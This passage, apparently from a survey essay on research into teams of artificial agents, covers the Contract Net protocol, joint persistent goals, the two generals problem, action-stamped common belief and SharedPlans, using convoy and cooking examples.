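# Research on teams of artificial agents and what it tells us about cooperating AI systems

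## What collaboration between agents means and how its study began

Research on teams of artificial agents studies how several computer programs or robots, sometimes together with people, can pursue one goal as a group. It began in earnest in the 1980s, and much of it starts from a comparison between a convoy and ordinary traffic. Drivers who decide to travel somewhere as a convoy are a team, while drivers in ordinary traffic are not, even though they also act at the same time and use signs and rules to coordinate their movements. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) uses this comparison to argue that joint action takes more than simultaneous, coordinated individual actions, because the members must also be aware of and care about how the group's effort as a whole is going.

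The difference is clearest when something goes wrong. Drivers in city traffic steer round a stalled car and continue their own trips, while drivers in a convoy stop to help and have usually agreed on checkpoints and signals for such trouble. Grosz (1996), in *Collaborative Systems (AAAI-94 Presidential Address)*, contrasted the convoy with driving in Boston, where drivers may all want the same empty space ahead without sharing a goal, and can even become rivals for it. Driving in a convoy takes effort that driving alone does not. In return, according to Cohen and Levesque (1991) in *Teamwork*, an agent gets a way to share the load that withstands certain failures and misunderstandings.

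Researchers describe agents using words from everyday psychology, with fairly fixed meanings. An agent is a program or robot that perceives, decides and acts with some independence, such as a self-driving car in the convoy. A belief is something the agent takes to be true, rightly or wrongly. The second car may believe that the exit is two miles off when it is one. A goal is something the agent wants to be true, such as being at the lake by noon. An intention adds a commitment to act, as when the lead driver intends to take the northern road. Levesque and colleagues define intending an action as being committed to having done it while believing throughout that one was doing it, so a driver who reaches the northern road through a lucky wrong turn has not carried out the intention. Intentions also constrain each other, a point Grosz took from the philosopher Michael Bratman. In her example,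 a cook who has promised a main course for six o'clock cannot also plan to study at the library until six.

Describing groups requires a few more terms. A recipe is the set of steps, with their constraints, for doing an action. A convoy's recipe might be to leave at nine, refuel in the second town and regroup at the bridge. Mutual belief means that everyone believes something, believes that everyone believes it, and so on without end. Two drivers who shake hands on a nine o'clock start mutually believe that they leave at nine. Coordination is fitting one's actions to those of others, with or without a common goal, as drivers do when they take turns at a junction. Collaboration is working jointly towards a shared goal to which the participants are committed, as the convoy does when it waits at the bridge for its last car. Grosz and Kraus (1996) treated collaboration as a special type of coordinated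 activity, so it always involves coordination, though much coordination involves no collaboration. These terms do not presuppose that a program has a mind. A designer may store an agent's beliefs and intentions as explicit data, or may use the words only to describe how the agent behaves.

### From sharing out tasks to sharing goals

Early researchers wanted to spread one large problem over many computers, none of which had enough information to solve it alone. Davis and Smith (1981), in *Negotiation as a Metaphor for Distributed Problem Solving*, called this distributed problem solving and stressed that the solvers cooperate without central control. The solvers are also "loosely coupled", meaning they spend most of their time computing and little of it exchanging messages. Such a system needs a way to decide which computer works on what.

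*The Contract Net Protocol* (Smith, 1980) describes a way for computers in a network to assign tasks, modelled on business contracts. A node (one computer in the network) with a task to give away becomes that task's manager and announces it to other nodes. The announcement contains a short description of the task, the conditions a bidder must meet, the information a bid must supply, and a deadline. The other nodes rank the announcements they receive, and an idle node bids on one that suits it. The manager ranks the bids and awards the task to the best bidder, or to several. Each winner, now called a contractor, does the work and reports the result. These roles last only as long as the task. A contractor may also split its task and announce the pieces, which makes it a manager too, and one node may hold both roles at once for different contracts.

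Smith tried the protocol on a simulated network of sensors that had to keep a map of the vehicles moving through an area. In his worked example, node 25, which can process signals but cannot sense, announces a task for nodes in the same area that have sensors. Node 42 bids with its position and a list of three sensors, and the award instructs it to use two of them. Managers look for several types of sensor spread over the ground they cover, while a sensor node looks for the nearest manager, because distance makes communication harder. The sensor node therefore waits for further announcements and bids just before the deadline of the nearest manager it has heard from. Smith called this choice by both sides mutual selection, and it is the main difference between his scheme and one in which a central scheduler assigns the work.

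No single failure can block all bidding, and a manager that detects a failed contractor can announce the task again. Smith acknowledged that the protocol suits problems that break into fairly independent subtasks with little need for global information, and that the programmer still has to work out what each message should contain. A more important limit for the study of teams is that contracts link a manager to each contractor but don't link the contractors to one another. Smith showed how agents can settle who does which task and gave managers a message for cancelling work, but he did not specify what obligations contractors have to one another.

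Philosophers were asking at about the same time what makes an action joint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* recounts an example of John Searle's in which people are scattered about a park, rain starts, and each runs to a shelter in the middle. The same people could make exactly the same movements in an outdoor dance performance, but they would be acting together only in the performance. In *Collective Intentions and Actions*, first published in 1990, Searle (2010) argued that the difference lies in a special attitude of the form "we intend", and that this attitude is primitive, meaning that no set of "I intend" attitudes adds up to it.

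Bratman took the opposite view in 1992, arguing that shared intention can be built from ordinary individual intentions if these refer to one another and the participants' plans mesh. Searle had already attacked a similar account by Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells it, he imagined a graduating business-school class who have learnt from Adam Smith that selfishness benefits everyone. Each graduate sets out to get rich, and thereby intends to do his part in helping humanity. The graduates seem to meet the account's conditions, but they are plainly not acting together.

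This dispute matters for software because, if collective intention is primitive, an agent programmed only with ordinary beliefs and intentions lacks something it needs to collaborate. If it is not primitive, ordinary beliefs and intentions are enough, as long as the agent has the right ones about its partners. The best-known teamwork theories of the 1990s were based on the second view. Levesque and colleagues wrote that a convoy appears to act as a single agent with its own beliefs and goals, but their definitions reduce the group's attitudes to those of its members. Their central idea is the joint commitment, a team goal that members may not drop without telling the others. Grosz and Kraus instead described a group's plan, which they called a SharedPlan, as a set of interrelated beliefs and intentions held by the members.

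Programmers then turned such theories into teamwork models, which are general rules built into each agent for committing, communicating, monitoring and repairing as a team member. Other researchers studied human-agent teaming, in which people and artificial agents work interdependently on one task. This raised questions about trust and explanation that do not arise in a team of identical programs. Others let agents learn to coordinate through practice instead of following rules that a programmer had written. An agent that has practiced with one partner may still fail with another, and this problem led to the study of ad hoc teamwork, meaning cooperation with partners an agent has not trained with or agreed on a method with beforehand. Since about 2023, much of the new work has been about language-model agents, whose decisions come from a large language model that can use tools such as a web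 browser or a code editor. Their developers often set up a team by giving copies of one model different roles and letting them exchange messages in plain English.

### Grosz's claim that collaboration cannot be patched on

Barbara Grosz gave her presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle in August 1994. She wanted computers to be partners in solving their users' problems, whereas the software of the day was at best an obedient tool. In one of her examples, a user asks a system that maintains a computer network to test the connection between two machines, Mars and Saturn. The system finds that Saturn is down, says it will deal with that first, restarts the machine and then runs the test. When the user later asks it to verify an address, it finds the entry wrong and corrects it, instead of returning an error message as a tool would have done in both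 cases.

Grosz argued from such cases that designers must build the capacity to collaborate into a system from the start, because they cannot add it afterwards. Her main premise was that a group plan is more than a set of individual plans with gaps for the partners' actions. If two players build a tower together, one with blue blocks and the other with red, they need mutual belief about the recipe. Each must also intend that the group build the tower and that the partner succeed in their part, and neither intention has a counterpart in a plan for one agent. She and Kraus called the second intention intending-that. It keeps one cook from taking the pan that the other needs, and it may lead him to buy her ingredients while he is at the shop. Grosz concluded that an agent that can represent only its own future acts cannot have such an intention, and so cannot form plans for joint activity.

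When Grosz and Candace Sidner first proposed their model of collaborative plans, planning researchers resisted it. Colleagues told them that if they thought harder, they would find a way to break these plans down into individual ones. The blocks example was meant to persuade people who were unconvinced by examples from conversation.

Even if she is right about plans, her conclusion about engineering does not quite follow. If a group plan contains more than individual plans, a solitary agent needs something added before it can collaborate, but not necessarily from the start. A programmer might write a competent solitary agent and later add a module that handles commitments to partners. To find out whether that works, we would have to look at actual systems rather than the tower of blocks example.

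Grosz also left room for very simple collaborators, such as ants, which recruit nest-mates to carry food, presumably without reasoning about anyone's intentions. She cited a theorem by Michael Bender and Donna Slonim about robots that must learn the layout of a network of one-way streets in which all junctions look alike. One robot cannot do this in a feasible number of steps (polynomial time), even if it may drop a fixed number of pebbles as markers. Two robots can do it without pebbles because, unlike a pebble, the second robot can catch up with the first. The robots hold no model of each other's beliefs; Bender and Slonim built the collaboration into the algorithm. "Designed in" therefore covers everything from explicit reasoning about beliefs and intentions to a fixed routine, and evidence that agents do well without such reasoning would not refute her.

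Her claim would be weakened if agents designed to work alone, and later joined with little more than a message channel and some instructions, helped one another, shared information and replanned as well as agents built for teamwork. Nobody could run a serious version of that test in 1994. Language-model agents come close to it, since developers typically train the underlying model first and assemble the team afterwards. But the human writing on which such a model trains is full of people collaborating, and some developers now train for teamwork as well.

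### Members who want the same outcome

Most research on teamwork assumes that the members want the team to succeed. In the early systems this assumption was easy to overlook, because one designer wrote every node. A contractor in Smith's network does not exaggerate its sensors' capabilities to win an award. Its bids are binding, and if it wins several awards, it queues them. But the bids are binding only because the programmer wrote every node to honour them. A contractor that belonged to another company might bid for everything and serve only whoever paid best.

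Mohamed and Huhns, who compared definitions of benevolence in agents, credit Jeffrey Rosenschein and Michael Genesereth with naming the benevolent agent assumption, the premise that agents have common or at least nonconflicting goals. Rosenschein and Genesereth (1985) dropped this assumption in *Deals Among Rational Agents*. They modelled agents with disparate goals that can communicate and make promises, and showed that some mutually beneficial activity is possible only through such deals. Kraus (1996) continued in this direction in *An overview of incentive contracting*, describing techniques that a self-motivated agent can use to get another to take over a task in return for a reward.

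Grosz used an example about house painting to distinguish a teammate from a hired helper. If Bill and Leslie agree to paint their house together, and Leslie goes to the hardware store for her own supplies, she should at least consider picking up Bill's paint. If Sharon has hired Leslie to scrape and prepare the walls, Leslie owes her only that work. Grosz complained that research on negotiation and task allocation had mostly studied agents who, like hired helpers, had no shared goal, and that nobody yet knew how a real commitment to the group would change the results. So two bodies of work developed in parallel, one on agents that share a goal and one on agents that bargain.

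Many AI systems now in use fall between full cooperation and full competition. One firm's purchasing agent and another's sales agent both want a sale to go through, but they disagree about the price. Researchers call this a mixed-motive setting because the participants' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The buyer's agent may have good reason to report a delay honestly and equally good reason to conceal how much its owner would pay. A result from a team with one goal can show that agents are able to keep each other informed, but it is much weaker evidence that they will do so when they benefit from withholding information.

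### Kinds of evidence

Claims about teams of agents rest on very different kinds of evidence. A proof shows that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions, but not that the assumptions hold anywhere. The two-robot theorem, for example, assumes that the robots start together, can recognise one another and can communicate. A simulation shows that a mechanism runs and how its parts interact, but in an environment the researcher designed, which is usually tidier than the real world. Smith called the negotiation rules in his simulation tentative and said they needed further analysis.

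In a competition, the builder of a system doesn't choose the task, and rivals have every reason to expose the system's weak points. But a winning entry differs from the losers in many ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why it won. Grosz mentioned that three robots from Georgia Tech had won the office-cleaning event of a 1994 robot contest, and suggested that problems can be easier to solve when viewed from a group's perspective. She rightly called this a hunch, since the team may have won because of better motors or vision. Separating such causes takes an experiment, in which researchers change one feature, hold the rest steady and compare the outcomes. Experiments give the best evidence that a feature of the team made the difference, at least for the tasks and participants studied, though the finding may not extend to a longer task or a different partner.

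Case reports describe what happened when people used a team of agents for real work. They can reveal failures that nobody had thought to test for, and one well-documented failure is enough to prove that it can occur. But they seldom include a comparison group, and the people who built the system often wrote the report. A review can show where many studies agree, but it also carries over their weaknesses and any bias in which results were published.

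## Theory: joint commitment and the duty to inform teammates

Suppose two drivers, A and B, set off together, with A leading until B knows her way home. Each intends to do his or her part as long as the other does, and they mutually believe that both have this intention. Tuomela and Miller had proposed essentially this account of joint intention, and so had Grosz and Sidner. Levesque and colleagues argued that it does not describe a convoy, because the arrangement can end too easily.

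They assumed that a rational agent gives up a goal once it believes the goal is achieved or impossible. If A realises on the road that he doesn't know where B lives, he stops intending to lead her there, and nothing in the agreement keeps him from speeding away and leaving B puzzled. If B realises that she now knows the way, her goal is achieved, and she may pull over to enjoy the scenery without considering how A will interpret it.

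Considerate drivers do little better. Even if neither makes such a discovery, each may think the other has. When A takes an unexpected turn, B may make other plans because she wrongly concludes that he can no longer lead her. When B pulls over with engine trouble, A may drive on because he wrongly concludes that she knows the way. Even if A would stop for her, B may not know that, and may keep driving a faulty car for fear that he will misread her stopping. Similar doubts can arise about what each thinks the other thinks, and so on without limit.

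### From individual to joint commitment

To find what such a convoy lacks, Levesque and colleagues began with commitment in a single agent. In their notation, lightly adapted here, BEL(x, p) means that agent x believes p, and GOAL(x, p) means that x wants p. The sign ◇p means that p is true now or at some later time, and □¬p means that p is false from now on. UNTIL(a, b) means that b stays true until a becomes true. The signs ¬, ∧ and ∨ stand for "not", "and" and "or". An agent's persistent goal to achieve p, held for the reason q, is then:

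PGOAL(x, p, q) = BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ UNTIL(BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q), GOAL(x, ◇p))

In words, x believes that p is not yet true and wants it to become true. It keeps this goal until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that the reason q no longer holds. Levesque and colleagues called such an agent "fanatically" committed, since it doesn't drop the goal out of boredom or because something better turns up. They conceded that a better definition would let an agent drop a goal that conflicts with a more important one.

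The obvious way to extend this to two agents is to treat the pair as one agent, with mutual belief in place of belief. Write MB(x, y, p) for "x and y mutually believe p", and MG(x, y, p), a mutual goal, for their mutual belief that each of them wants p to come about. The first attempt at a joint persistent goal is then:

JPG(x, y, p, q) = MB(x, y, ¬p) ∧ MG(x, y, p) ∧ UNTIL(MB(x, y, p) ∨ MB(x, y, □¬p) ∨ MB(x, y, ¬q), MG(x, y, p))

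This definition fails as soon as one member learns something the other doesn't, a flaw that Levesque and colleagues credited Henry Kautz with noticing. Suppose A alone discovers that p is impossible. He must drop the goal, so the two no longer have a mutual goal. But according to the last clause, the mutual goal lasts until they mutually believe that p is achieved, impossible or pointless, and they don't yet mutually believe any of these, because B has learned nothing. The clause is therefore false. Since it was a claim about the future, it was already false when they set out, so they never had a joint commitment.

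An individual who finds a goal impossible automatically knows enough to give it up. A team does not, because one member can know what the others don't. It wouldn't help to let the commitment lapse whenever mutual belief in the goal breaks down, since any uncertainty about a partner would then dissolve the agreement, as it did in the first convoy. Levesque and colleagues instead weakened what each member may assume about the other. An agent x has a weak goal towards p, relative to y, if one of these three conditions holds:

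- ¬BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p): x does not believe that p is true yet and wants it to become true.
- BEL(x, p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, p)): x believes that p is true and wants x and y to believe this mutually.
- BEL(x, □¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇MB(x, y, □¬p)): x believes that p will never be true and wants x and y to believe this mutually.

Call this WG(x, y, p), and write WMG(x, y, p) for the mutual belief that both agents have a weak goal, that is, MB(x, y, WG(x, y, p) ∧ WG(y, x, p)). The final definition differs from the first attempt only in what has to last:

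JPG(x, y, p, q) = MB(x, y, ¬p) ∧ MG(x, y, p) ∧ UNTIL(MB(x, y, p) ∨ MB(x, y, □¬p) ∨ MB(x, y, ¬q), WMG(x, y, p))

Both members start out wanting the goal p. After that, each can count on the other to be either still pursuing p or trying to tell the team that p has been achieved or is impossible.

### Why the definition leads members to communicate

Levesque and colleagues proved that if A and B have a joint persistent goal to achieve p, each also has p as an individual persistent goal. Their theorems leave out q, the reason for the goal. At any later moment when A believes neither that p has been achieved nor that it is impossible, the pair can't mutually believe either, because mutual belief includes A's belief. So A still has a weak goal, which here can only mean wanting p. This answers Searle's question of where the individual intentions come from if a joint intention is not a sum of them.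 It also means A can't give up merely because he suspects that B has.

Two further theorems concern a member who privately learns that p is impossible or has been achieved. If A comes to believe that p is impossible, he drops p, and strictly speaking the joint persistent goal ends. But the last clause of the definition still requires him to keep a weak goal, because the pair do not yet mutually believe that p is impossible. Since he can no longer want p, he must want them to reach that mutual belief. He must keep wanting this until they do, so it is a persistent goal in its own right. The same reasoning applies if he learns that p has been achieved. Both proofs need a condition that rules out his changing his mind about p in the meantime.

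When A sees that the team has succeeded or failed, she will normally have to tell B, unless B was there to see it too. This duty follows from being jointly committed, so nobody needs to write a separate rule for it. Levesque and colleagues compared this to everyday contracts. A contractor must be able to show the client that the work is done, which may be why contracts normally specify something to deliver and why a contract merely to think about something would be strange.

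With a joint commitment, the same journey goes differently. The drivers are jointly committed to A leading and B following until B knows her way. When B recognizes the way, she privately learns that the team has achieved its goal, so she has to let A know, for instance by signalling, rather than simply turn off. If A finds that he doesn't know where she lives, he has to tell her. If B stops with engine trouble, A can't just drive on, because she hasn't signalled that she knows the way and he has to assume that she is still following. If A takes an odd turn, B may suspect that he is lost, but she is still committed to following him and can rely on him to tell her if he is.

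Some of what we expect from a convoy requires slightly more than joint commitment alone. Levesque and colleagues defined a joint intention as a joint commitment to have done an action while mutually believing, throughout, that they were doing it. People maintain this mutual belief by saying "Ready" before they lift something together, or "uh-huh" while someone is giving them instructions. The definition also implies that someone who has done his part will want to do it again if his partner's part went wrong. But no one is committed to his own part in isolation, so if one of two people can't lift her end of a piano, the other has no reason to lift his.

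A joint commitment can make an agent do unnecessary work. A may keep searching for B's street while B is trying to signal that she has recognised it. Levesque and colleagues thought this persistence was rational, because A knows that B is committed to telling him if his efforts are futile, and because the project would fail if each member quit at the first doubt. They compared this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game theory problem in which two people who each choose what is best for themselves get a result that neither wants.

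The argument assumes that B really is committed, since only then is it rational for A to rely on B, but the theory offers no way to check this. If either suspects the other's goals, or even believes that the other suspects him, they have no joint commitment by this definition. Levesque and colleagues acknowledged that parties to international treaties often lack joint commitment for this reason.

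### Entering and leaving a joint commitment

The definition describes agents who are already a team. In *Toward a semantics for an agent communications language* (1996), Smith and Cohen showed how agents could form a team by exchanging messages. They strengthened the weak goal so that whatever the agent wants, whether p itself or mutual belief about p, is a persistent goal. An agent can hold such a goal towards someone who has not yet agreed to anything.

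They also added a fourth case to the weak goal, for a member who privately learns that the reason q no longer holds. Under the original three cases, this member would have had to keep pursuing a pointless goal until the team mutually believed it was pointless. With the fourth case, he can stop at once, provided he sets about telling the others.

Suppose B asks A to lead her home. Her aim is for A to do so and to commit himself to it because she wants it. If he merely drove past her house on his own business while she followed, her request would not have achieved this aim. She cannot guarantee that he will agree, so Smith and Cohen also specified a minimum that she is committed to bringing about: A must believe it to be mutually believed that she has taken on this commitment towards him. If she thinks that even this has failed, perhaps because he didn't hear her, she will ask again.

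If A then refuses, he tells B that he will never take on the commitment, which frees her from her own. If he confirms, he tells her that he has taken on the matching commitment. Smith and Cohen proved that if both agents mutually know that the request and the confirmation were made, they have a joint persistent goal. Because B commits herself by making the request, her obligations begin before A's. If a passer-by gives her directions while A is still deciding, she already owes A an explanation.

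In *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997), Tambe applied this exchange to larger teams as part of STEAM, the software he used to build teams of simulated helicopter pilots. One member sends the request to all the others, and the team forms its joint commitment only when they have all confirmed. Members resend messages that fail to get through. A single refusal prevents the commitment, and Tambe left open how the members might negotiate after a refusal.

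Team members must establish mutual belief that the job is done before the team can dissolve. When A tells B that he has done what she asked and she believes him, both can drop the goal itself, but they still need that mutual belief. In Smith and Cohen's example, B establishes it by replying that she believes him. Human conversations often end with a similar acknowledgement.

This account deals less well with an agent that changes its mind. If A confirms and later abandons B because he has lost interest, we would want to say that he broke a joint commitment. But by definition, the members of a joint persistent goal go on wanting it until they have a permitted reason to stop. If A stops without one, the definition was never met, so there was no joint persistent goal for him to break. Smith and Cohen admitted this in a footnote and said that they were working on it. This is a serious gap for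 anyone who wants to hold agents to their agreements, because the definition covers only agents who keep their commitments. The proofs also assume that no agent ever wants another to believe something false.

### The problem of the two generals

Smith and Cohen's result assumes mutual knowledge that the messages took place. Levesque and colleagues had made a similar assumption for simplicity, that a team can always reach the correct mutual belief about its goal. They put aside the case in which a member finds that it can't communicate with the others. The two generals problem shows how much these assumptions leave out. Jim Gray introduced the problem in 1978, and Halpern and Moses's *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (1990) analysed it in terms of what each general knows.

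Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy in the valley. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too. They can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or captured. General A sends the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. A doesn't know that it arrived, so B sends the messenger back with an acknowledgement. That arrives too, but B doesn't know it did, and he realises that A would not attack without it. So A must acknowledge the acknowledgement, and the generals are no closer to being able to stop. Each message that arrives adds at most one level of knowledge of the form "A knows that B knows that A knows".

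A short proof shows that no cleverer scheme will help. Suppose that some scheme works, and take the smallest number of delivered messages after which the generals attack. With no messages delivered, B would not know about the plan, so the number is at least one. Whoever sends the last of these messages attacks without knowing whether it arrived. The scheme guarantees that if one general attacks, both do, so the receiver must attack even if that message is lost. One fewer delivered message would therefore have been enough, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number.

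Halpern and Moses derived this from a more general result. Common knowledge has the same endless levels as mutual belief, but what people know must also be true. They proved that if the generals follow a correct scheme, whenever they attack it is common knowledge that they are attacking. They also proved that when messages may fail to arrive, sending them cannot make anything common knowledge that would not have become so without messages. Since the generals would not attack without messages, under any correct scheme they never attack.

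Reliable delivery does not guarantee common knowledge. Suppose every message arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and the sender can't tell which. The sender must wait a full second to be sure that the receiver has the message. The receiver can't tell whether the message was quick or slow, so it must wait another second to be sure that the sender is sure. Each further level of knowledge about what the other knows takes another second, and common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the two never reach it. If both sides knew that delivery always took exactly one second, or if they shared a clock and the sender wrote the time on the message, they would have common knowledge after one second. But Halpern and Moses argued that practically all real systems have some uncertainty about timing, and that, strictly speaking, even people talking face to face never gain common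 knowledge of anything new.

People and computers nevertheless coordinate all the time. Halpern and Moses explained that only exactly simultaneous action requires common knowledge, and most tasks don't need exact simultaneity. If every member will receive a message within a few seconds of the others, they can act within a few seconds of one another. If messages may be lost, no scheme can guarantee that when one general attacks, the other will follow, even eventually. But if messages get through often enough, a scheme can make it very likely that both will attack.

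The result complicates joint commitment but does not make it impossible. When B signals that she knows the way, she has to keep trying to establish mutual belief until they have it. If either driver might miss a signal, no number of signals and replies will make her news common knowledge. But the definition requires only mutual belief. Drivers who assume that a reply gets through can mutually believe that the trip is over, though they will occasionally be wrong. Halpern and Moses described the same compromise in databases whose copies record a transaction at slightly different times and so briefly disagree. The definition of a joint persistent goal does not specify how much such disagreement a task can tolerate, so an engineer has to decide.

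In a footnote, Levesque and colleagues had mentioned another way out, which is to include an expiry date in q, the reason for the commitment, so that the commitment ends when the date passes. This is more useful than they made it sound. Halpern and Moses pointed out that if everyone can see the same clock, then at five o'clock it becomes common knowledge that it is five o'clock, without anyone sending a message. Two drivers who agreed before setting off that their convoy would end at five would both be released then, even if their signals had failed on the way.

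### Acting together without common belief

For over 25 years, theorists widely assumed that joint action requires common belief (also called mutual belief). In *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) argued that this is not quite right and gave a counterexample involving two generals. General Y finds an enemy she is too weak to defeat. She knows that General Z will arrive at noon the next day, but she can't wait. As her training recommends, she sets traps to block the enemy's retreat and leaves a soldier behind to tell Z about them. At 11:30 the next morning, she receives a false report that Z has been captured and concludes that the plan has failed. At noon Z arrives, hears about the traps and attacks, and the traps stop the enemy from escaping.

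Friedenberg and Halpern thought it clear that the two generals defeated the enemy jointly. Yet the generals never had common belief in what they were doing. Before noon Z did not know that there was an enemy, and from 11:30 Y believed that Z would never come. Each did, however, have the right beliefs when acting. When Y set the traps, she believed that Z would attack and that, when he did, he would believe that she had set them. When Z attacked, he believed that she had set them and had expected him to attack. Such beliefs about each other's beliefs can be nested to any depth.

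Friedenberg and Halpern's "action-stamped common belief" requires each member to believe, whenever it acts for the group, that all members do their parts when they are supposed to. It must also believe that the others believe this whenever they act, and so on. Members don't need to hold these beliefs at other times. The membership can also change, as when some firefighters start work before anyone knows who else is coming.

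They used a rescue case to show why this matters to designers. An earthquake has destroyed a building, and rescuers can either wait a week for heavy machinery or go in now and brace the roof so that a robot can remove it piece by piece. Bracing the roof makes it more dangerous for them to leave. They go in, expecting the robot in two or three hours, but it takes nearly eight. By then, the robot can't tell whether the rescuers have given up on it. A robot programmed to require common belief would not start, and everyone would have to wait for the machinery. A robot programmed to require only action-stamped common belief would start, because the rescuers had the right beliefs when they braced the roof. The case is invented, but a programmer who followed the older theories to the letter could easily make this mistake.

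Friedenberg and Halpern also proved that action-stamped common belief is necessary and sufficient for joint behaviour, provided that behaviour counts as joint only if no member acts for the group without believing that all members do what they should. This condition excludes two bank robbers who, unknown to each other, each disable half of the alarms on the same day. The proof is short and would work for any belief that members always have when they act, so the result depends mostly on the condition. Anyone who thinks that a team can act on a reasonable hope that others will do their parts will reject the condition, and Friedenberg and Halpern agreed that such hope is enough for some broader kinds of cooperation. They also accepted Olle Blomberg's argument that partners need not believe that they share an aim, as long as each expects the other to act as required. Levesque and colleagues'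 definition, which begins with a mutually believed goal, would exclude such partners.

The 2023 result does not replace the duty to inform teammates. General Y's false news was harmless only because she had already finished her work. If the plan had also required her to close a road at noon, she would have stayed away, and Z would have attacked without her. Under a joint commitment, she would have tried to tell him at 11:30 that the plan was off, and his reply might have corrected her mistake. The weaker condition is also of little use to the two drivers, because Friedenberg and Halpern still require common belief for actions that must happen simultaneously, and in a convoy one driver has to lead while the other follows throughout the trip.

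## Theory: SharedPlans and plans no member fully knows

A joint commitment gives team members a reason to tell one another when their goal is achieved or hopeless. It gives less guidance on how to divide the work or how much each member needs to know about what the others are doing. SharedPlan theory addresses these questions. It began as an attempt to explain conversation.

To answer people sensibly, a computer often has to work out the plan behind their words. If someone mentions a date tonight and asks you to pick something up at the florist, you should probably buy roses, not a potted plant. Earlier programs could draw some such inferences, but they assumed that the speaker has the goals and the hearer discovers and serves them. In *Plans for Discourse* (1988, published as a book chapter in 1990), Grosz and Sidner called this the master-slave assumption. It may suit a single request,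 but in a longer conversation two people usually develop a plan together.

Earlier theories also described the speaker as intending that the hearer intend to do something, although some philosophers held that people can only intend their own actions. Grosz and Sidner avoided this difficulty by starting from Martha Pollack's account of one agent's plan as a set of beliefs and intentions. They then divided the actions between two agents and added mutual belief. Two agents have a SharedPlan to do A if:

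- they mutually believe that each can do the actions that fall to him or her;
- they mutually believe that these actions together will achieve A;
- each intends to do his or her own actions, and to achieve A by doing them;
- they mutually believe that they have these intentions.

Grosz and Sidner also suggested how a conversation leads to such a plan. If one person tells a cooperative partner that she wants something, both may assume she wants to make a SharedPlan for it, unless they both know she can manage alone. The partner still has to agree, aloud or tacitly. After that, if she wants him to do something, and he can do it and thinks it will contribute, he will intend to do it unless he has a reason not to. They needn't spell everything out, because each can infer unspoken beliefs that the plan requires.

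In *Collaborative plans for complex group action*, Grosz and Kraus (1996) found three gaps in this model. It assumed that every joint action breaks down directly into actions by individuals, so a joint task could not contain a smaller joint task. It also failed to commit members to each other's success. Grosz and Sidner had meant to secure this commitment through the intention to achieve A by one's own actions, but that seemed to work only because their plans had a single layer of steps. Finally, partners often start without knowing a complete way to do the task, and the 1988 model named such partial plans but did not define them in detail.

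### Kate and Dan make dinner

In the revised theory, a group has a collaborative plan if it meets three conditions:

1. The members mutually believe in a recipe, which may be partial.
2. Each member intends that the group do the action, and that the others succeed in their steps.
3. There are individual or collaborative plans for the steps.

In Grosz and Kraus's main example, Kate and Dan agree to make dinner. Kate will make the appetizer, Dan will make lasagna, and they will make the dessert together. This division is their recipe for dinner, and they must mutually believe in it. Kate also needs her own plan for the appetizer, and Dan needs one for the lasagna. For the dessert they need a second SharedPlan inside the first, so they must both know the dessert recipe and who does which part of it.

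Kate and Dan can have different reasons for cooking together. Kate may be hungry, while Dan wants company. Under Levesque and colleagues' definition of a joint persistent goal, by contrast, both members have the same reason, q.

Dan doesn't have to know how Kate will make the appetizer, but he has to believe both that there is some recipe by which she can make it and that she has chosen a recipe she believes she can follow. He could believe either without the other, for example if he thinks that she is a better cook than she realises or that the recipe she trusts won't work.

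The difference between what Kate knows and what they both know shows up in the logic as the position of one symbol. Write ∃R for "there is a recipe R such that", CAN(k, a, R) for "Kate can make the appetizer by R", and PLAN(k, a, R) for "Kate has a complete plan to make it by R". In simplified notation, with MB for mutual belief as before, Grosz and Kraus require both of these:

∃R PLAN(k, a, R)

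MB(k, d, ∃R [CAN(k, a, R) ∧ PLAN(k, a, R)])

In the first line, Kate has a plan that uses a particular recipe. In the second, ∃R comes after MB, so Kate and Dan mutually believe only that some suitable recipe exists and that she has a plan to use it. Moving ∃R in front of MB would require Dan to know which recipe it is.

A group can have a complete plan that none of its members could write out. Kate knows how to make the appetizer and Dan the lasagna, and perhaps neither could do the other's job. The plan consists of all the members' beliefs and intentions taken together, so Grosz and Kraus concluded that only the group as a whole has the SharedPlan.

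### Intending to act and intending that a partner succeed

Kate intends *to* make the appetizer and intends *that* Dan be able to make the lasagna. An agent can intend to do only its own actions, and only those it believes it can do. Such an intention commits the agent to working out how to do the action and eventually to doing it. Intending that a partner succeed does not commit the agent to working out the partner's method. If Dan is whipping egg whites for the dessert, Kate need not plan how to whip them. But she shouldn't take the mixer or ask him to plant the vegetable garden while he does it, and if the whites won't whip, she might discuss the problem with him.

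Suppose Kate and Dan own only one lasagna pan, and Kate thinks of making spinach squares, which require the same pan. Grosz and Kraus call this a potential intention, one she has not yet checked against her existing intentions. Under one of their axioms, an agent may not hold two intentions that it knows to conflict, whether they are intentions to act or intentions that something be so. Making the squares would conflict with Kate's intention that Dan be able to make lasagna, so she drops the idea and considers mushroom puffs.

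The theory also requires her to intend that Dan succeed in the particular step he has taken on, because her intention that they make dinner would not have been enough to stop her from taking the pan. She could have taken it on the grounds that Dan could make spaghetti instead, and they would still have had dinner.

The axiom works only for conflicts that an agent knows about. If Kate doesn't know that Dan's lasagna calls for mushrooms, she may use all of them in her puffs without breaking any rule. To catch every such conflict, each cook would have to work out every way the other might proceed, or they would have to keep each other fully informed. Grosz and Kraus considered both impractical. They required only a minimum of shared knowledge and expected designers to add more where an unforeseen conflict would be serious.

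Intending that a partner succeed can also lead to active help. If Kate believes that Dan won't be able to cook because he has to collect his child, and that she could collect the child herself, she will consider doing so. Partners may help even when help isn't necessary. While chopping onions for his sauce, Dan may chop an extra one for Kate's puffs. Under Grosz and Kraus's rule, he helps if doing so would reduce the dinner's burden on him by enough to justify the effort. Because the rule counts only the burden on the helper, it gives Dan no reason to chop the onion if Kate's extra work doesn't affect him. A designer who wants more generous teammates would have to count the burden on Kate as well.

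### Partial plans and hired help

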